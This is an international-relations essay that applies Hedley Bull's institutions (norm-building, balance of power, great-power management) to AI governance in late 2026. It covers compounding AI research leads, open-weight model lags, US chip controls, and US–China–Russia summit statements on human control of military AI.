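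Environmental stewardship also took a long time to become established. More than 25 years passed between the start of the mass movement in the mid-1960s and universal recognition at Rio, and at the same pace a norm that began with the alarm of 2023 would reach that stage around 2050. Supporters of the model can reply that governments no longer have to start from nothing, because they have the United Nations, standards bodies and national regulators, and that they created the first AI institutes within a year of ChatGPT. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends expanding the existing network of bodies instead of concentrating governance in one place. Eco-Business' *Can the world build institutions fast enough to govern AI?* points out that climate agreements did not require countries to adopt identical policies, so AI rules need not either.

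The reply is right about how fast governments can create organisations. But UNEP was running within about a year of Stockholm, and the slow part was agreeing who should bear the costs and getting governments to pay them. Existing bodies can quickly spread the wording of a norm without doing much to solve either problem. The ozone agreement better supports the case for speed, because governments went from an alarming discovery to a treaty in two years. Like ozone-depleting chemicals, frontier AI comes from only a few companies. But those chemicals had a substitute, whereas a government that gives up a dangerous model cannot buy a harmless one that provides the same military advantage.

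AI does have one advantage over the environment as a subject for a new norm. Falkner emphasises that states did not adopt environmental stewardship to preserve international order, but they would have that motive with AI, since loss of control could destroy the states themselves. Falkner notes that even realists, who expect states to compete for power whatever their stated aims, can imagine them cooperating against an ecological apocalypse or an approaching asteroid. However, developing AI can give a state a lead over its rivals, which an asteroid cannot.

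A serious AI accident could hasten change, but not necessarily for the better. Falkner thinks worsening climate change might either convince states that they share a threat or set them fighting over scarce resources. After such an accident, governments might likewise agree on common limits, or each might decide that only its own developers were safe enough to continue.

### The position in December 2026

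By Falkner and Buzan's criteria, AI safety was not a primary institution in December 2026. It was roughly where environmental protection stood in the late 1960s. Public concern was widespread and specialised government bodies existed, but states had not collectively declared a duty to keep AI safe. Secondary institutions had developed furthest, but even these relied mostly on the goodwill of companies. The norm of AI safety was more firmly established in European law than in American or Chinese practice, and it had barely affected the older institutions.

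AI stewardship most lacks a powerful state to promote it. Environmental stewardship spread because powerful states, above all the United States, promoted abroad a duty they had accepted at home. In 2026 the United States rejected any such role on AI. China called for global rules but had yet to open its own leading developers to outside scrutiny, and the European Union had rules but few of the leading developers. An American election could change the US position, as the Democrats in Antalya hoped one would on climate.

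## Can a balance of power check an AI lead that compounds?

Governments will keep to a norm of AI safety only if they have reason to care what other governments think. A state far enough ahead in AI might have no such reason. Bull relied on the balance of power to keep any state from reaching that position. This is difficult with AI because a lead may compound. If better AI speeds up the leader's research, its rivals could fall further behind while still deciding how to respond.

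### What the balance does in Bull's account

Bull took his definition of a balance of power from the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. In *The Anarchical Society*, he gave the balance three functions. The general balance has prevented any conqueror from turning the system of states into a universal empire. Local balances have protected weaker states from being absorbed by a strong neighbour. Both have also allowed the other institutions to operate, since a state that nobody could resist would have little need of law or diplomacy. Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, points out that the balance is therefore the foundation of the other four institutions, though he thinks its role in the book is less straightforward than Bull acknowledged.

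Bull thought the main purpose of the balance of power was to preserve the system of independent states, not to keep the peace. States have fought wars to maintain the balance and have sacrificed small countries to it, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did when they partitioned Poland. For AI, the balance therefore addresses one risk, that a single state gains a decisive advantage, and does not directly address misuse or loss of control.

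Bull calls a balance between two powers, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, simple, and a balance among three or more, as in eighteenth-century Europe, complex. The weaker power in a simple balance has to build up its own strength, but in a complex one it can also look for allies, so a complex balance can survive large inequalities. Frontier AI is close to a simple balance, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. China can therefore do little about an American lead except develop AI faster or try to hold the Americans back, for instance by threatening sabotage.

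Bull also distinguished the actual balance of power from the one people believe exists. In the winter of 1939–40, many people thought Germany and the Western allies were evenly matched, but a few weeks of fighting the next spring showed they were not. The same mistake is easy to make about AI because developers keep their newest models to themselves.

A balance of power can be fortuitous or contrived. A fortuitous balance arises without anyone trying to maintain it, while a contrived one exists at least partly because states pursue it as a policy. Only a contrived balance fits Bull's idea of an institution, which depends on common goals. The balance in AI so far looks mostly fortuitous, since Chinese companies have commercial reasons to build good models and the American government says it wants to stay ahead.

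### How often balances have formed

The American theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that balances of power form whether or not anyone intends them. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) set out to disprove his claim that "hegemony leads to balance through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence for such claims came from modern Europe, where no state managed to conquer all the others.

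A companion article by Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, reports eight case studies of other international systems, including the Assyrian empire, Rome's conquest of the Mediterranean and the rival states of ancient China. The cases together cover more than 2,000 years and show no general tendency towards balance. States sometimes armed or allied against a rising power, but often too little or too late. The Chinese case is a problem for Bull's admirers, because the system in which Buzan found a working balance ended in 221 BC, when Qin conquered the last of its rivals.

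Wohlforth and his co-authors explain the failures partly by free-riding, since each threatened state hopes that another will resist in its place. Rulers were also often unsure which neighbour was the real danger. Even when they knew, they had trouble copying the reforms that had made it strong, because those reforms threatened powerful people at home. Empires usually stopped growing because they could not govern distant territory or because new powers arrived from outside the system.

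Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), which summarises a review of this book and three others, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory but is compatible with a weak version, in which states do balance but the system does not necessarily end up balanced.

This counts against Waltz more than it does against Bull, who thought that states had to work at a balance. But it means nobody should expect a balance in AI to appear by itself. Two of the historical causes look different for AI. A rival can copy more easily, because it can reproduce a successful method within months without overturning its social order. But AI could also remove the limit that stopped many earlier empires, because a government that could automate much of its administration and policing would find it easier to rule people far away.

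### How fast a small lead could grow

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measure models' "time horizon" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. On METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year.

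Suppose a follower stays three months behind the leader and both double their time horizons every 3.6 months. The leader's time horizon is then always about 1.8 times the follower's (2^(3/3.6)).

If the leader's AI speeds up its research, its doubling time might fall to 3 months while the follower's stays at 3.6. In a year the leader would then double four times and the follower 3.33 times, and the ratio would rise to 2^(0.83 + 0.67), or about 2.8. This example speeds up the leader only once, whereas in a lead that compounded, the leader's doubling time would keep falling. The table adds a case in which each of the leader's doublings takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months.

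| Leader | Follower | Time elapsed | Ratio of task lengths | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | Doubles every 3.6 months | Any | 1.8 | 3 months |
| Doubles every 3 months | Doubles every 3.6 months | 1 year | 2.8 | 4.5 months |
| Doubles every 3 months | Doubles every 3.6 months | 2 years | 4.5 | 6.5 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | Doubles every 3.6 months | About 2 years | 20 | About 7 months |
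| Doubles every month | Doubles every month | Any | 8 | 3 months |

The lag, meaning the time since the leader was where the follower is now, is a poor guide to the size of the lead. The two cases that last about two years have nearly the same lag, but one ratio is more than four times the other. The last row shows that the ratio can also grow without any increase in the lag, if both sides speed up. A government that hears its country is "only three months behind" should therefore ask how much AI now advances in three months.

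The figures describe task length, not power, so a model that can handle tasks 2.8 times as long does not make its owner's armed forces 2.8 times as strong. Equal ratios of task length can also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI models from 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

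The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would probably affect the leader and the follower alike, so it matters less for the ratio between their horizons.

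An AI lead gives a state preponderance only if the state can turn it into something rivals cannot resist. In December 2026 China and Russia could still retaliate with nuclear weapons against a country with better AI models. For now the general balance rests more on those weapons than on AI, and it would fail only if AI allowed one side to neutralise them. Local balances are more fragile. Between two neighbours without nuclear weapons, a few months' advantage in hacking or drone warfare could decide a conflict, especially if a great power supplied only one of them.

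### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The best evidence of compounding comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, whose staff use the company's own models to build the next ones. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months, and METR thought AI was probably the main reason they were still improving at the faster pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of the estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

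Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace takes a much larger increase in research labour. Part of the progress comes from using more chips to train each model, so to double the overall pace, improvement in methods must speed up two- to threefold. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must grow four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain from their internal models at about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but one depends on a very simple model and the other on people's impressions of their own work.

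OpenAI publishes more detail, and its results are more mixed. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks needed to run finished models. An earlier OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* and published in September, warned that overall progress would probably be slower than the company's measures of research activity suggested, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

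Critics think that the standard tests exaggerate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that models can complete, known as time horizons, with OpenAI's and Google's own data on internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizons estimated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, and real research is messier. Naam's figures are a strong reason not to treat estimated time horizons as a description of ordinary work. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

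Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the gains may not keep compounding. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models provide more research labour, this labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. Davidson now thinks the link from better models to more labour is much stronger than he used to believe, so he expects AI to automate its own research sooner. But he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow the process later, and he does not treat a runaway acceleration as inevitable.

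The balance of power also depends on who can use the best AI agents. If American and Chinese researchers can use equally good ones, both speed up and neither pulls away. A lead compounds only if the leader's tools stay better than its rivals', which is most likely when the leader keeps its best model to itself.

### The public gap and the hidden one

The gap between the best public models on each side is small. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. When Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no open model had improved on it. The best American open-weight model,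 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Chinese models do not seem to be falling further back. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model scored 55 on another index at launch, three points below the leader and slightly above the best models from OpenAI and Google. SemiAnalysis describes a longer history in which open models repeatedly catch up with the frontier, which then moves ahead again.

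Other measurements are less favorable to open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its reports on *Open-weight models* include an October estimate of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more to governments than most other skills. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

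METR's finding also changes what the shorter lag means. If the whole frontier sped up as much as Anthropic did, a 64-day lag in late 2026 covers about as much progress as a 128-day lag did before October 2025, and 128 days is almost exactly DeepSeek-R1's lag. By this rough estimate, Kimi K3.1 Pro came no closer to the frontier in capability than DeepSeek-R1 had, although its lag was half as long. So there is no sign that the public lead is compounding, but the evidence that China is closing the gap is also weaker than the shorter lag suggests.

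All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's staff attributed their twelvefold gain to internal models. If the company never releases its best tools, the real gap could be growing while the public one stays the same. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so outsiders cannot be sure whether the public comparisons understate or overstate the gap.

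Competition gives companies a reason to withhold evidence of how fast they are advancing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions were a sensible precaution against rivals, but they leave foreign governments with an alarming conclusion about Anthropic's speed and little of the evidence they would need to judge it.

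The "missile gap" shows how such uncertainty can encourage an arms build-up. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. This belief helped build support for a large American missile programme before satellite photographs revealed that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was well ahead. Satellites cannot photograph a model's abilities, so a mistaken belief about AI could last longer.

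### How rivals catch up and how the leader holds them back

The quickest way to catch up is to learn from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. American companies and security agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘, 2026) treats Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model after those defences were in place. Moonshot says the gains in the earlier Kimi K3 came from its own changes to the model's design. The later improvement shows that Moonshot does not depend entirely on copying, but not how much copying helped.

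Distillation works only on models that a rival can query. A developer could prevent it by no longer releasing its best models, but would lose most of its sales. This secrecy would weaken the balance of power by hiding the leader's position and making it harder for others to catch up.

Open-weight models help countries that have no leading developer. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta can download a model about three months behind the frontier and run it on its own computers, where no foreign supplier can switch it off. This especially supports local balances of power, because rival neighbours can both use the model. But the wide distribution that prevents one state from dominating AI also makes misuse harder to stop, because criminals can use the same models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working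 attacks on six releases of the browser.

Middle powers could in principle combine against a leader, as states did in the complex balances that Bull described. Some of them control parts of the chip supply. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of those chips. But three allies with mediocre AI models cannot combine them into an excellent one, as they could combine armies, so they would have to pool their chips, money and researchers in a joint project. That takes years and encourages the free-riding that Wohlforth and his colleagues found in the ancient world. Most of the countries that control the chip supply are also American allies that have accepted some American leadership in AI, and they use their position mainly to slow China.

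The United States has gone furthest in holding a rival back. It already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared buyers there would pass them on. American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt if the seller reports the deal.

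In Cotra's simple model, if labour and computing power are equally important in finding better methods, a developer that loses half its computing power for experiments slows down by about 29 per cent (1 − √0.5). But AI systems that do research also run on chips, and if the developer has to halve its AI labour as well, its pace falls by half. So the more AI automates research, the more chip controls affect the labour as well as the experiments.

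The effect of the controls will depend on enforcement. Officials have to decide what counts as significant and trace who owns each customer, and Chinese companies have a strong reason to hide their ownership behind intermediaries. In the longer term, the controls give China a stronger motive to make its own advanced chips. If it succeeds, the United States will lose its best means of slowing a Chinese programme.

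Chip controls are an odd kind of balancing because the strongest state is trying to stop the next one from catching up, whereas threatened states normally combine against the strongest. American officials could say they are preventing Chinese preponderance, which would be a good reason by Bull's standards if China were about to overtake the United States. But the official justification is broader and amounts to a policy of staying ahead rather than keeping a balance. In its announcement of the rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), called the United States the global leader in "super intelligence technology" and said it wanted to promote the use of American technology worldwide.

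### Whether balancing slows AI down

A balance of power can restrain what the leader does with its AI without slowing anyone's development of it. The obvious way to balance a rival in AI is to train better models oneself. A government that sees the other side gaining will want its developers to work faster, and may excuse them from safety tests that take time. Balancing this way reduces the risk of domination but increases the risk of an accident, because more of the work happens under pressure and two or more developers at the frontier could lose control of a model instead of one.

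A good counterargument comes from arms control, Bull's own specialism. A state that is behind will rarely accept limits that keep it there. In 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union, which had far fewer, turned it down. In 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal, they agreed to limit their missiles. If AI follows the same pattern, China is more likely to accept a ceiling on development when it has nearly caught up. This contradicts the view of American officials, mentioned earlier, that China negotiates only because it is behind. Both views could be partly right, since a country that is behind has reason to negotiate but not to sign an agreement that keeps it behind.

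In the nuclear case, restraint came only after a race in which the Soviet Union reached parity by building more than a thousand missiles in under a decade. The world survived that race because missiles do nothing unless someone launches them. An AI model can cause harm during development, and the two governments may not reach the point where limits suit them both.

Little's work on the balance of power suggests how states might avoid that race. He distinguishes an adversarial balance, which results when rivals each seek an advantage, from an associational one, which states maintain together because they see a common interest in it. In AI, an associational balance would require the two governments to accept rough equality, give up hope of a decisive lead, and slow down together. Each would also need a way to check what the other was training. Neither government had offered such an arrangement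 by December 2026.

A large lead could be safer than a balance, as supporters of American primacy would argue, because it gives the leader time. With rivals three months behind, American developers can pause for at most about three months before a rival catches up, whereas a two-year lead would let them spend much longer making a dangerous model safe. But the lead helps only if they pause. The November chip rule slows Chinese developers and places no limit on American ones, who also compete with one another.

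## Will the great powers manage AI risk together?

Two rivals can accept rough equality in AI only if they arrange it together. Bull thought great powers sometimes cooperate in this way as part of great-power management, the last of his five institutions. European powers practised such management through regular consultation after 1815, and the United States and the Soviet Union did so less consistently during the Cold War.

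### Six functions of the great powers

In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull lists six ways great powers can contribute to order. They can manage their relations with one another by preserving the general balance of power, avoiding or controlling crises, and limiting wars. In dealing with everyone else, they may use their local preponderance, respect one another's spheres of influence, or act jointly as a concert or condominium. In a concert the powers coordinate their policies, while a condominium is closer to joint government. The last column below applies Bull's list to AI.

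| Function | Cold War example | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the general balance | The 1972 limits on American and Soviet missiles | Neither country seeks a decisive lead |
| Avoid and control crises | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 | Each warns the other about a model that has escaped control |
| Limit war | Joint pressure for a ceasefire between Israel and its neighbours in 1973 | Neither lets AI start or widen a war |
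| Use local preponderance | Soviet control of Eastern Europe | Each makes its partners follow safety rules in return for chips or models |
| Respect spheres of influence or responsibility | American restraint when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 | Each answers for the developers in its own sphere |
| Act as a concert or condominium | The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely an American and Soviet draft | The two write common rules for the most dangerous models |

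Spheres of responsibility suit AI quite well, because AI companies have home governments. If the US government were responsible for American developers and the Chinese government for Chinese ones, each would know whom to call about a dangerous model, and neither would have to inspect the other's companies. But open-weight models would still spread between the spheres, since people in one can download them from the other within hours.

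An essay on E-International Relations criticizes Bull's account for "theoretical confusion", and it is hard to tell where great-power management begins. Preserving the general balance is already the role of another institution, the balance of power, and using local preponderance looks much like hegemony. Management must therefore require something more, presumably that the powers intend to keep order and that others accept their right to do so. An American rule that slows Chinese AI development would not count as management just because it happened to make the world safer.

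None of the six functions deals with loss of control over an AI system, because Bull was writing about conflicts between states. Later scholars have widened the idea. Cui and Buzan (2016), in *Great power management in international society*, trace the institution from the eighteenth century and examine how its purposes and legitimacy changed as security came to include more than military threats. *Contemporary Great Power Relations* includes in great power management leadership on collective problems that threaten international society, alongside preventing war between the great powers and resolving smaller crises that could lead to it. Preventing a loss of control would fit this wider definition.

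The wider role is also harder. Two governments can usually prevent a war between themselves by deciding not to fight, but to prevent an AI accident they also need to know which models are dangerous and make companies act on that knowledge.

### Why other states have to accept the managers

For Bull, a great power needs military strength, but other states must also recognise its special rights and duties, and its own leaders and people must believe in those rights and duties. According to E-IR, Bull's great powers hold their position partly "by right", whereas American realists look only at material capabilities. Bull therefore excluded Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany, which had enormous armies but were not accepted as managers of the system.

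Great powers also have a practical reason to seek consent from other states. Two powers that wanted to stop terrorists from getting a dangerous model would need other governments to pass laws, share intelligence and investigate suspicious buyers. They could bully some governments into helping, but willing partners usually do the work better.

Great powers can lose this consent. Bull had become increasingly disenchanted with the United States and the Soviet Union, and in *The Great Irresponsibles?* (1980) he asked whether they still deserved to be treated as responsible managers. The Soviet Union had recently invaded Afghanistan, and President Carter had asked the US Senate to delay its vote on a new treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Both countries were as strong as ever, but other states had less reason to trust them with special rights when neither seemed willing to restrain itself.

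*Special Responsibilities* (Bukovansky, Clark, Eckersley and colleagues, 2012) developed the idea of special duties further by studying nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance. In all three, governments gave some states responsibilities that others did not share, then argued about who owed what. The clearest example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being but required them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up such weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

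A bargain for AI like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might let the United States and China keep developing the most capable models if they accepted inspection and shared the benefits. Countries without leading developers would agree not to build such models. Those countries would have good reason to be suspicious, since many non-nuclear states think the nuclear powers never kept their promise to disarm.

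Bukovansky and colleagues also found that American power varied widely between security, economic and environmental problems. Countries may therefore accept American leadership on nuclear weapons but reject it on AI. The American realist Stephen Walt points out in *Review of Special Responsibilities* (2013) that governments sometimes claim special responsibilities to win support at home for a costly policy, and sometimes to exempt themselves from rules that weaker states must follow. One way to tell whether a claimed responsibility is a real duty or an excuse is to ask what the government gives up by accepting it.

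### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this commitment in their accounts of the meeting. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

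The danger they were addressing is real. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. A system that automatically launched missiles in response to such a warning could have started a nuclear war.

The statement serves the third of Bull's functions, limiting war, but the two leaders probably gave up very little by making it, because a head of government already has strong reasons not to hand the decision to a machine. The statement also leaves open how much an AI system may influence the person who decides. If a president has six minutes to decide and an AI system reports that missiles are coming, he is formally in control but may have little basis for disagreeing.

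### The Beijing protocol

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, American and Chinese officials turned to the misuse of AI by third parties. Lawder reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. This is closer to a concert, because the two powers would act together against a danger from others. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because neither wanted more countries to have them.

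Misuse should be the easiest AI risk for the two governments to manage together, since criminals who break into banks may attack either country. Yet a serious protocol would burden China more than the United States. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and once a developer has released the weights, neither government can take them back from criminals. American companies mostly keep their best models on their own computers, where they can at least refuse a customer. Both sides could easily accept a protocol that only required developers to guard their unreleased models, but it would do little about models that criminals can already download.

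Such a protocol is compatible with a race, because a developer can keep its models from terrorists and still train more dangerous ones. Stronger security might even help the leader stay ahead by making its methods harder to steal.

### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had reached an understanding on military AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). He used the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. He first said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the same interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

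If a human must take part in every military decision, an army cannot let a drone choose its own targets, and ships may have to give up automatic defences that shoot down incoming missiles. If only the launch of a major operation needs a human, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and leave the rest to AI. The United States and China could each follow whichever rule they preferred and accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

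China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a different emphasis. Its *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement between the leaders, and it does not mention military decisions.

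Xinhua's Chinese-language account includes more about Trump. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Yang and Wang (2026) report that he wanted closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. He also called both countries very powerful and said they should jointly lead and promote world peace and stability. If he meant it, he was proposing something like a concert of two. Neither of Xinhua's accounts contains the promise that Bessent called a major achievement of the trip.

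Trump described the result more loosely. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

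The three accounts don't contradict one another, and leaders often settle a principle before officials write the details. Bessent may have been right about what Trump and Xi said in private. But other countries cannot hold either government to a promise without knowing its terms. In 2024 both governments at least published the same commitment.

### Three presidents and a declaration

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met together in person. *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi told the other two that "major countries shoulder special responsibilities". Trump said that, as nuclear powers, they had a special and important responsibility for world peace. Putin spoke of their shared responsibility for upholding the United Nations Charter. The three presidents'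 language was close to Bull's own.

Xi also covered several of Bull's functions, apparently without meaning to. He asked for crisis communication to reduce misjudgments among the three powers, and he asked each of them to stay out of the others' internal affairs. He urged them not to challenge one another's "red lines", which could amount to respecting spheres of influence. Putin offered to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance.

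The joint declaration contained much less than the speeches. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the official text, which has four points, none of them about AI. The leaders committed themselves to reforming the United Nations and planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum. They agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction". They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

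The White House also published the declaration, as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (The White House, 2026), listing the United States first in the title where Xinhua had listed China first. So the governments could agree on a document and publish it the same day when they wanted to.

The sentence on nuclear war dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used it. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. The sentence still has some value, since Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But the leaders added little to it in Shenzhen. Hilotin (2026) notes in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that they gave no deadline or format for their dialogue. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired in February.

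China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The three powers had been counting these weapons for decades and still could not agree to negotiate about them, so they were hardly ready to negotiate about AI models, which nobody knows how to count. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin admitted the declaration was not ambitious and said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

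### Limits on use and limits on development

As far as outsiders know, none of these agreements limits the development of AI. Even if a president personally approved every missile launch, his country's companies could still train models that nobody could control. The Beijing protocol concerns who obtains powerful models and does not restrict how powerful they may become. The channel for warnings about serious incidents, which Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September, might help after something has gone wrong.

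According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting.

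Judged by Bull's view of the Concert of Europe, the United States and China were far from managing AI risk together. According to *Coral Bell and the Concert of Power*, he thought the members of a concert had to share the aim of keeping a general balance. The United States did not have that aim in AI, because it wanted a lead. China spoke of respect and fairness, but it was behind and so had an interest in equality. Nobody knows whether it would still want a balance if it were ahead.

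Earlier governments also found it easier to limit the use of a weapon than its development. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their production. Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, and German chemists had discovered much deadlier nerve agents. Yet the armies fighting in Europe hardly used gas against one another, mostly because each side expected the other to retaliate with gas.

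This is encouraging for the rule that humans should make military decisions, because mutual fear might keep both sides to it. It is less encouraging about loss of control. Stored nerve gas is dangerous mainly if somebody uses it or it leaks, whereas an AI model may act on its own before any government decides to use it.

A limit on use could still make a limit on development easier, since a believable promise about military use would give governments one less reason to race. But the promise would have to cover more than keeping a human involved, because a government that expects to lose a war to AI-designed weapons will not feel much safer if a human orders the attack.

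### Whether two powers are enough

An agreement between the United States and China might be enough, at least to begin with. Nearly all the leading AI developers are in these two countries, whose governments can regulate them. A treaty among nearly 200 states would take years, and many governments without such developers could delay it. Once the two powers agreed on limits, they could use their control over chips, models and markets to persuade others to follow.

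In 1962 the British politician John Strachey expressed a similar hope about nuclear weapons. In *On the Prevention of War*, which Bull cites in his chapter *The Great Powers and International Order* (Bull, 1977), Strachey hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union would use their combined power to keep these weapons from spreading. The two countries did something like this through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only a handful of states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1968.

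The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is perhaps the best precedent for starting small. American, Soviet and British negotiators finished it in Moscow in less than two weeks, after years of failure in larger talks. It banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and more than 100 countries eventually joined. France and China refused, and China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. But the treaty still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, because the biggest testers had signed it. Such exceptions would matter more for an AI agreement if one careless developer outside it could cause a catastrophe, although at present any such developer would probably be some way behind the leading ones.

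A two-power agreement on AI would also be harder to check. Instruments could detect nuclear explosions in the air from far away. But an armed drone that waits for a human to approve its target may look exactly like one that does not, and its owner could switch from one to the other with a software update. Because human approval takes time, an army that expects its enemy to drop it has a reason to drop it first.

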